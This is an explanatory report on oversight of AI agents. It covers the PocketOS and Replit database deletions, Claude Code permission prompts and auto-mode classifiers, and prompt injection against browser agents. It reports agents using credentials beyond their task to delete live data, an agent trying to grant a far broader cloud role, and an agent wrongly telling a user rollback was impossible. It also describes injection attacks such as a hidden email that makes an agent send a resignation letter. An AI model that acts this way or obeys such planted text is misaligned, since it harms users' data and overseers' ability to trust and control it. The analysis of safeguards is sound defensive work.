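When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a common version control program, unless the user asked for them. A request to delete a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's intent covered this case but its wording did not. People who write lists of forbidden actions will often miss some, which is another reason to limit an agent's access as well.

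### The weekend without the data

The newest backup Crane could find at first was three months old, so he restored it. By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental offices that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer businesses were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

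PocketOS stood to save a little time on a routine task, but much of the disruption from the mistake fell on the rental businesses and their customers.

The data was eventually recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News article, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said the recovery took 30 minutes, counted from when his team connected with Crane. Neither figure includes the earlier wait. Crane's original post says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

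Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back, and Leib reports that both companies confirmed the data was restored. Early reports that three months of data were permanently lost are therefore out of date. PocketOS and its customers still lost time, and perhaps some business that weekend.

### What PocketOS and Railway dispute

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have limited the token's access. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full control. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and a project token could be narrowed to a single environment. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind available, with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option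 gave too much access.

Abdelwahab answers only part of Crane's complaint. He describes tokens that cover fewer places, but not one that can only change domains. He mentions more detailed permissions only for a separate login method intended for outside apps. If PocketOS needed the token for domains on its live site, a token limited to production might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum's thread on Railway's own forum, one user also wished for scoped keys, while another thought customers would be fine if they did not leave a production key in a random file.

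PocketOS was responsible for where the token was stored. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critical commentary, asks why the company was storing it in its code. Crane says only that the token was in an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab says it was on the user's machine, so it may not have been in the code. Either way, the agent could read it. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, which is misleading if Crane is right that the agent went looking for it. A developer who lets an agent read a computer's files also lets it use any working credentials in them, including any the developer has forgotten.

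The accounts of the backups also differ. Crane says Railway kept volume backups on the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. He says the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy Railway used to recover the data. Both accounts could be accurate, since a backup that only the hosting company can find is of little use to a customer who urgently needs the data.

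Crane criticizes Cursor by pointing to its claims that its guardrails can stop commands that might destroy production systems, and says that it had failed to enforce such limits before. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either. Crane says that his project had explicit safety rules, but doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether an approval step failed or was never switched on.

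### Which single change would have helped

Any of several changes could have prevented the deletion or made it much less serious.

| Change | Likely effect at PocketOS | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A token limited to staging | Railway refuses to delete the production volume | The job needs access to production |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS cancels the deletion and keeps its data | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
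| Recent backups in a separate account | PocketOS restores the data itself and loses only the newest records | The copies are old, incomplete or untested |
| Approval outside the agent's control | The deletion waits for a person | The person misunderstands what they are approving |

A narrower token applies the principle of least privilege, and it is the only one of these changes that does not depend on someone reacting in time. Removing the token from the agent's reach would have worked just as well, and PocketOS could have done that without Railway's help. A short-lived credential would also have helped if it had expired before the agent found it.

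Delayed deletion was probably the most useful thing Railway could have provided. With a delay, a request only schedules the deletion, and the owner can cancel it in the meantime. Railway already did this for people who deleted a volume through its dashboard, but the agent's request went through an older route that skipped the delay. Crane says he contacted Railway's executives publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for him. PocketOS might have been offline for a few minutes instead of struggling through a weekend.

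A 48-hour delay may be too short for anyone to notice a deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before anyone is back at work. Firms can reduce this risk by alerting a person whenever a program schedules a deletion.

Separate backups could have shortened the outage, though they would not have prevented it. If PocketOS had copied its database to another company's servers at 2 a.m. each night, it would have lost 13 hours of new records in a deletion at 3 p.m., and could have rebuilt some of them from payments and emails. PocketOS would have had to keep the login for those copies where the agent could not find it. Otherwise, an agent that deleted the database by mistake might be able to delete the backups too.

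Crane wants every destructive request to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would not be enough if the agent could type it too. A message to a phone is better, provided it states plainly that the request will delete the live database. PocketOS's agent identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and a developer who expected work on staging might have approved a request showing that string without realising what it referred to.

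A delay and a separate backup can protect a small firm without requiring it to predict what an agent will do. They also protect against faulty scripts and mistakes by tired employees. But they can't help once an agent has sent data to the wrong person, so the firm still needs limits on access.

### What Replit and Railway changed

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build software with AI, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor. As the blogger Vanlightly recounts, Lemkin had told it not to touch anything during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. The agent then told him the database could not be rolled back, but he tried anyway and recovered his data.

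Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. That addresses the problem directly as long as the agent has no credential for production, but PocketOS's agent found one.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware interprets the company's explanation as an apparent admission of some responsibility. Abdelwahab also says Railway will review how customers choose a token's access, a weaker commitment than the change to deletions.

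Railway has tools that treat changes to a live system more like changes to code. Its "staged changes" feature collects proposed changes, such as removing a database, and shows the user what will differ before any take effect. Railway's own agent must submit destructive operations for this review. Abdelwahab also recommends that outside agents connect through a Railway service with a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and access only to projects the user selects. Crane had warned customers against that service because he believed it used the same permission system as the token in his case. Abdelwahab's description suggests that the service is safer than a token left in a file, but his claim that an agent using it cannot "go rogue" is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project.

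Agents are also getting easier access to recovery tools. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (September 2026) announced commands that let people and agents restore a database to an earlier moment and manage its backup schedule. A restore creates a separate copy and leaves the original in place, so a mistaken one should do little harm. A mistaken change to the backup schedule could be worse, because nobody would notice it until they needed the missing backup.

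## Permission prompts in Claude Code as a form of oversight

If PocketOS's agent had needed a person's approval before deleting anything, that person might have stopped it. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to show the user each command by default and wait for approval before running it. Both firms and individuals use Claude Code, and Anthropic has published figures on how they respond to these approval prompts. The figures call for some caution, because Anthropic is measuring its own product and has used them to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

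### The permission settings

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a record of the safety features of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code needed permission to run shell commands, edit files, and read files outside the folder where it started. A shell command is a line of text that makes the computer run a program, so approving one can allow anything from listing a folder's contents to erasing it. Users can choose how many of these decisions to make themselves.

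| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| Plan mode | The agent first presents a plan, which the user accepts or rejects |
| Manual approval | The user sees each command and allows or refuses it |
| Allow rule | Commands of a kind the user has already allowed run without a prompt |
| Auto mode | A second AI model allows or blocks the command |
| Bypass permissions | The command runs without a prompt or a second model's check |

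An allow rule is a standing permission, like the "always allow" setting in Meta's Muse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass setting, so many users had stopped relying on prompts before Anthropic changed the default.

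Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026, as *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* reported. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in auto mode the agent can freely read and edit files inside the project, while shell commands go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the output of the agent's tools. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

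After a block, the agent usually tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. That choice may not cover every agent in a session. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that agents in a workflow do not simply inherit the session's permission mode.

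### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier figure, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

A better test is to show people a command they clearly should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed only six that testers refused.

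The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Even if real developers were three times as alert, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands in the trial, which favours auto mode. A classifier may do worse when the danger depends on something only the user knows, such as which of two databases is live.

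### Too many prompts

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which users stop reading requests because there are so many and nearly all are harmless. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to a separate Anthropic study. At one prompt every three minutes, that would be 400 decisions a week.

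Some independent evidence suggests a similar pattern in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period.

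Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Better code would justify more approvals and attract fewer comments. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute to longer queues rather than closer reading. Claude Code accounted for under 2% of the reviews, and judging a finished pull request differs from answering a prompt during a task. The study therefore gives modest support to Anthropic's claim that people check less as they get used to approving.

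### What a prompt leaves out

Users who read every prompt can still approve something harmful, because the text of a command may reveal little about its effects. Wu and colleagues give the example of a common command that clears out old build files and compiles a program again. Instructions stored in the project determine which files it deletes. The prompt looks the same whether the command will remove only files that the computer can easily recreate or the source code and its history.

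A prompt can also fail to show whose authority the agent is using. Like the bare login in the flight example from Surapani and colleagues, "Allow this action?" doesn't show who authorised the action or within what limits. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a web address, and the agent asks permission to contact the hosting company. The request seems reasonable, so the developer clicks yes. But the key the agent would use might belong to an administrator and cover every database the company owns, much as PocketOS's token did.

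A more useful prompt would show the developer that the agent is about to use an administrator's key for a task that only involves a web address. Somebody would have to connect the permission system to the company's records of keys and their owners, which is harder than displaying a command. The prompt would also take longer to read, so it would only work if such prompts were rare.

### Approval that comes too late

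Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment, a message or a change to a record "records consent too late". Once a coding agent's change is live, a detailed list of what the agent altered helps only with repairs.

A study of 63 public documents on AI agents, 46 of them research papers, describes a "reduced-supervision paradox". An agent becomes more useful as its user has to watch it less, but less watching means relying more on permissions, logs, checkpoints and ways to repair mistakes. The study examined how visible these safeguards were in the documents. Tool access was clearly visible in 40 and records of the agent's activity in 37. Only six clearly showed where a checkpoint came in the process, two showed how to recover from a mistake, and one showed how people could challenge an action.

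The sample was not representative, and companies may have safeguards they haven't described publicly, so the counts don't establish how many agents lack checkpoints. They do suggest that buyers who rely on public documents will find it much easier to learn what an agent can do than to learn when someone can stop it.

### Checking the steps that change something

If people can answer only a few prompts well, it matters which actions trigger one. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied records of agents fixing software bugs and doing simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. They separated "mutating" steps, which change something outside the model, such as cancelling a booking, from steps that don't, such as looking one up. They then looked for the earliest wrong step that turned a successful attempt into a failure.

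Each additional error in a mutating step cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline tasks and up to 96% in the retail tasks. Errors in other steps had little effect. For an agent that succeeds four times out of five (odds of 4 to 1), a 92% cut would reduce the odds to 0.32 to 1, a success rate of about 24%. Cuadron and colleagues therefore propose adding verification before mutating steps.

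This gives businesses a reason to require approval before an agent issues a refund, but not before it searches for the order. People also seem to take some approvals more seriously than others. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people don't approve everything.

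*SABER* measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they kept data safe. Wu and colleagues describe a script for checking a project's software dependencies that read a file of passwords and keys, then tried to connect to outside addresses. The script made no lasting changes to files, so a rule that checked only for file changes would have missed it. Rules also need to check for access to secrets and attempts to send data out.

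### Whether experienced users monitor better

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to monitoring its work. The paper draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

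More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

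The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users still monitor the agent, but it does not show that they catch more harmful actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic does not count those separately.

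Interruptions are also hard to interpret as a measure of oversight. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this as good news, and it probably is. A rise in interruptions among customers, however, could mean closer attention, harder tasks or an agent that needs more correcting. The users also differ in how heavily they use the agent. The study covered people who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who trusted the agent less may never have used it that much.

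Anthropic's data on customers' agents suggest that difficult work gets less oversight, with people involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Claude made these judgements from the text surrounding each call. Anthropic checked some of them by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats the human involvement figures as upper limits.

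Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That supports reserving approval for a small share of actions, but 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million. If every call had the same 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call. These calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so an agent that writes to customers may take irreversible actions often.

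These data show that people have changed how they supervise agents, and they probably pay less attention to each action. To show that oversight improved, Anthropic would need to compare how many harmful actions users stopped in time under each approach. Users also need enough time to react when monitoring, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Monitoring works best for actions that are slow or easy to undo, such as most edits to code under version control.

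### How often the automatic check is wrong

Anthropic initially reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. At those rates, auto mode would miss three or four of the harmful actions and block about 40 harmless ones. Most of the blocks a user encountered would be unnecessary, even though auto mode stopped most of the harmful actions.

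Later tests, all by Anthropic or firms working with it, gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed synthetic attacks on the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest models with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of this result.

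Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the trial with paid testers, but an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so the people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

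In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. These prompts resemble the vague requests that people often make at work, which Anthropic's trial with clearly dangerous commands did not cover.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode and five other existing approval systems on 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm while carrying out a request. Harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks, depending on the system. The range was 35.3% to 94.1% in another 102 tasks, where the potential harm came from a program started by an ordinary-looking command. The researchers ran auto mode with models from other companies, so these figures do not measure the version that Anthropic sells. But they show how much an approval system can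 miss when it judges a command without observing what the command does.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and records the effects. A second model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.7% in the first set of tasks and 7.8% in the second, and Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the second set. Caper cannot take back a message or payment once it has been sent, so it has to cut off outgoing network access during the trial run, and a person or an automated check still has to decide in advance whether to allow such actions.

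### What a company can fix and a lone user cannot

A company administrator can set a default permission mode for everyone or turn off auto mode entirely. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Administrators can also add rules that block certain actions even when an employee asks for them. Arkolith's *Claude Code Auto Mode Becomes the Default Next Week* lists production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage and new grants of permission among the actions that auto mode blocks by default. Teams can change those rules and define which systems the classifier should trust. This lets a firm set limits based on what it knows about its own systems, but a mistake in the shared settings could affect everyone at once.

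Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A firm can make this review more effective by keeping it rare and giving it to someone who knows the system and isn't in a hurry to finish the task. It could also send approvers an occasional fake request, as in Anthropic's trial, to see whether they notice. An approval step that nobody tests may satisfy a formal requirement, such as the EU's duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, without stopping many harmful actions.

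A lone user can choose strict settings too, but nobody else holds them to that choice, and they can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut when they are tired and want the task done. They therefore benefit especially from limits that keep working when they stop paying attention. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts where commands can write files and which network connections they can make. Turning it on and keeping passwords for live systems off that computer would protect a tired freelance developer better than another prompt would.

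## Browser agents at work and at home

A developer can keep the passwords for live systems away from a coding agent. Restricting access in the same way is less practical for a browser agent, an AI agent that operates a web browser, because much of its usefulness comes from working in accounts where the user is already logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, views web pages, clicks and types as the user would. Perplexity's Comet is a similar browser, Anthropic offers an extension called Claude in Chrome, and Google has built an agent called auto browse into Chrome.

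Suppose Maya books hotels for her employer's trade fairs and uses a browser agent to compare prices. In the evening, she uses the same product to look for a holiday cottage. Her work browser is logged in to the company's email and customer database, and her home browser is logged in to her own email, bank and pharmacy. A web page that misleads the agent could do harm in either place, but somebody else is responsible for preventing this only when she is at work.

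### A harmless prompt injection

Suppose Maya asks the agent to summarise a recipe for lentil soup. The recipe's author has written at the bottom of the page that AI assistants should end every summary with a poem about lentils. The agent returns the ingredients, the cooking time and a four-line poem. The poem harms nobody, but a stranger with no access to Maya's computer or accounts has changed what her agent does.

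This can happen because the model receives the developer's standing instructions, Maya's request and the recipe page in one sequence, as text or images of text. The software can label the page as untrusted, and developers train their models to give such text less weight. But the label is just more input, and the model follows it only as reliably as it has learned to. Language models don't separate instructions from data as firmly as older software can. A well-written program sends a database its command and a customer's name separately, so the database stores the name as a name even if someone has typed a command into the name field.

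*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls software environments "mixed-trust by default". An agent can observe the user's wishes, ordinary interface text, deceptive prompts and output from a tool that an attacker controls.

Telling the agent to ignore every instruction on a web page wouldn't work, because it needs some of them. A recipe consists mostly of instructions, and a hotel's booking form may include an instruction to enter dates before choosing a room. The agent has to judge whether following an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that only seem to serve it.

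OpenAI found a more worrying example by attacking its own agent. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working in the inbox, the agent reads an email with hidden instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. It sends the letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

### The three conditions for serious harm

A prompt injection becomes dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider could have written, and can send or change something. Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on its Claude Opus 5 model similarly describes these attacks as especially dangerous when a model can both reach private data and act for the user. The agent in the recipe example read untrusted content but had no access to private data and no way to send or change anything. The agent in OpenAI's example met all three conditions because it was working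 in a real inbox, reading a stranger's email, and able to send messages.

An agent in a logged-in browser usually starts with all three. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, a 1995 rule that stops one site from reading another's data. A hotel's website therefore cannot read the email Maya has open in the next tab. But her agent can read both tabs, so the hotel's page may be able to get the email through the agent. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with agents. In four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site.

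Taking away any one of the three conditions makes a task much safer, but each has its cost.

| Condition removed | How Maya could do it | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent compares hotels while logged out of everything | Member prices, her saved preferences and booking through her account |
| Untrusted content | The agent uses only the company's own travel system | The rest of the web, including cheaper hotels |
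| A way to send or change something | The agent reads and recommends, and Maya makes the booking | Most of the time she hoped to save on forms |

None of these changes protects her completely. A logged-out agent can't leak her email, but hidden text on a page could still make it recommend a worse hotel. Company systems are also less trustworthy than they look, because they hold emails, invoices and shared documents that outsiders wrote.

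Removing the ability to send things is probably the easiest of the three to get wrong. An agent that cannot send email may still open any web address, and opening a page passes information to whoever runs the site. To make an agent read-only, a firm has to limit which sites the agent can open as well as which buttons it can press.

Maya could recover much of the lost usefulness by splitting the job into two sessions. In the first, a logged-out agent searches the open web and suggests three hotels. She picks one and types its name into a new session, where the agent can use the company's travel account but can't visit other sites. This takes her perhaps two extra minutes. She shouldn't paste the first agent's notes into the second session, because they might contain a hidden instruction.

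### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's report on Opus 5 includes a test for browser agents. Its 129 simulated tasks, which Anthropic kept out of the models' training, contain attacks by professional testers hidden in what the agent sees. Anthropic chose tasks in which the agent would always encounter the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. The attacker had ten attempts at each task.

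The models ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser. Anthropic tested them first without safeguards and then with auto mode. Here, auto mode combines the classifier that blocks dangerous actions with probes, which look for hidden instructions in incoming text. The figures below are for models that reasoned at length before acting.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Tasks with at least one success, no safeguards | Tasks with at least one success, auto mode |
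|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, attackers got through to Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in more than half of the tasks, so those models' protection came mostly from auto mode. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded in about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.70%), and all of those successes came from 11 tasks. If every attempt had had the same independent 3.70% chance, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 40 tasks. Some situations therefore seem much more dangerous for the model than others, which an average rate doesn't show.

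The zeros for auto mode are impressive, but they need qualification. Anthropic describes the test as adaptive, meaning that attackers refined their attacks after seeing how the model responded, but it doesn't specify whether they also adapted them to auto mode. This matters because, as Anthropic warns, a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The sample is also fairly small. If 2% of such tasks were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still find none about 7% of the time.

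Anthropic also left out Cowork with auto mode off, a setting that customers use. Cowork runs the probes even then, so neither column of the test matches this setting. These customers' risk presumably lies between the risks shown in the two columns.

On the other hand, Anthropic gave the attackers advantages that criminals usually lack. They could practise on the same tasks used in the test, while a real attacker doesn't know how the target has set up the agent and risks detection with every attempt.

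In a related test, the agent operated a computer's screen directly, and the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks. Opus 5 failed in one task, even with the probes on. The attacker was more persistent in this test and auto mode's classifier wasn't used, so the result doesn't contradict the zeros, but it is a reason not to treat them as proof of immunity.

### What independent testers have found

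The University of Washington study is independent and specifically about browsers. It found the weakness in four of seven products, but that count doesn't measure how often an attack on them would work. According to Darinor, the researchers ran their tests in late January and early February, and the companies may have changed their browsers since.

Gray Swan, a security firm, built a benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several AI developers. It is only partly independent, since Anthropic was a partner and published the results in its own report. The benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools, so the results are not specific to browsers. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The set is fixed, so the attackers did not adapt to each new model's defences.

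A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. With 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had them. The comparison therefore does not obviously favour Anthropic, although an independent tester would have been better placed to make it.

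Other companies' evidence is harder to use. OpenAI's account of its work on Atlas gives no success rate. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes testing auto browse on thousands of simulated websites, made to look real because models may behave differently if they detect a test. PromptArmor, a security vendor, claims in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider in business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Security vendors have an interest in finding weaknesses, while model developers would rather report few.

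Older figures show how quickly the results change. In 2025, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

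These numbers come from different tests, so they do not form a trend. Opus 4.8 did far worse in the 2026 browser test than Opus 4.5 did in the 2025 one, but harder attacks may explain much of the difference. The results do show that a rate means little without the number of attempts. Someone choosing a browser agent should ask for both, and should ask whether the attackers had practised against the product's actual safeguards.

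### Whether anyone can solve the problem

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of these attacks makes firm guarantees difficult. Seven months later, The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article based on Anthropic's reports of zero successful attacks.

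OpenAI's doubt and Anthropic's result are compatible, because Anthropic has shown only that every attack in one set failed. A guarantee would require a mechanism that blocks all possible attacks, including those nobody has thought of. Anthropic's result may still be good enough for many tasks, just as people use email although nobody has solved fraud.

OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do, using an AI model it trained to write prompt injections. The model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises its text and tries again. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and it had already sent one such version to all Atlas users by the time of its post. OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because they cannot see the agent's full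 reasoning. But the method can only fix weaknesses that the attacking model finds.

The acceptable rate depends on how many agents read the same malicious text. Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, ranks prompt injection among four critical threats in which attackers have a significant advantage. But its analyst Dennis Xu said at its June conference, in a point Gartner included in its published highlights, that indirect prompt injection, the kind hidden in content, is hard to automate because someone has to plant the malicious website or email by hand.

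Anthropic argues that such attacks can be done at scale, since a single text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it. Both points seem right, but they apply to different victims. An attacker who wants one company's files has to get a text in front of that company's agent, while one who doesn't care who the victim is can plant a text on a popular page. If a million agents read it and it works on one in 10,000, the attack still succeeds against 100 people.

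For now, deployers should give a browser agent only the access they could tolerate an attacker misusing. If one in 10,000 attacks succeeded, that would be acceptable for Maya's hotel search with the agent logged out, but less so if the agent could also export the customer database.

### What a firm can do

A firm can ban browser agents entirely, as Gartner advised in December 2025. *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025) quotes the Gartner report as saying that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

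Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons. Besides prompt injection, Gartner worried that an agent might act on poor reasoning, buy the wrong thing at the company's expense, or enter an employee's password on a fake website. It also expected some employees to have the agent complete their security training for them. Several of these worries rested on the complaint that AI browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security.

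Gartner's current position on the ban is less clear, because its June 2026 announcements don't mention AI browsers. They recommend layers of defence against prompt injection, including filters on incoming text, monitoring and regular testing. Gartner's *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, a notice for a briefing on 8 October 2026, predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit problems with access control, with prompt injection as a main way in.

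Gartner's more recent advice on agents in general is more graduated. TechRadar's *Sans garde-fous solides* describes the four levels of access Gartner recommends. At the lowest level, an agent can only read specified data, and only the person who asked sees the result. At the second, it can also propose actions. At the third, it can carry them out if a person approves each one. At the highest, it acts alone, under continuous monitoring and with a way to stop it and reverse what it did. An agent in a fully logged-in browser is technically able to act at the highest levels from the start, whatever level the firm intended.

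A ban is also hard to apply. Gartner defines an AI browser partly by its AI sidebar, and Thurrott's *Gartner* points out that Microsoft Edge already meets the definition and Chrome is moving towards it. A firm can hardly block every mainstream browser, so it would have to turn off AI features instead. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because the technology has already spread through companies. Gartner now warns, as Surapani and colleagues do, that overly strict rules on agents can push employees towards unapproved tools.

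Still, a temporary block is reasonable for a firm that has no other controls in place. The firm loses little if the agents are not yet very useful, and Hale (2026) reports in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that they still aren't very good at browsing on their own. The firm can lift the block task by task as it adds better controls.

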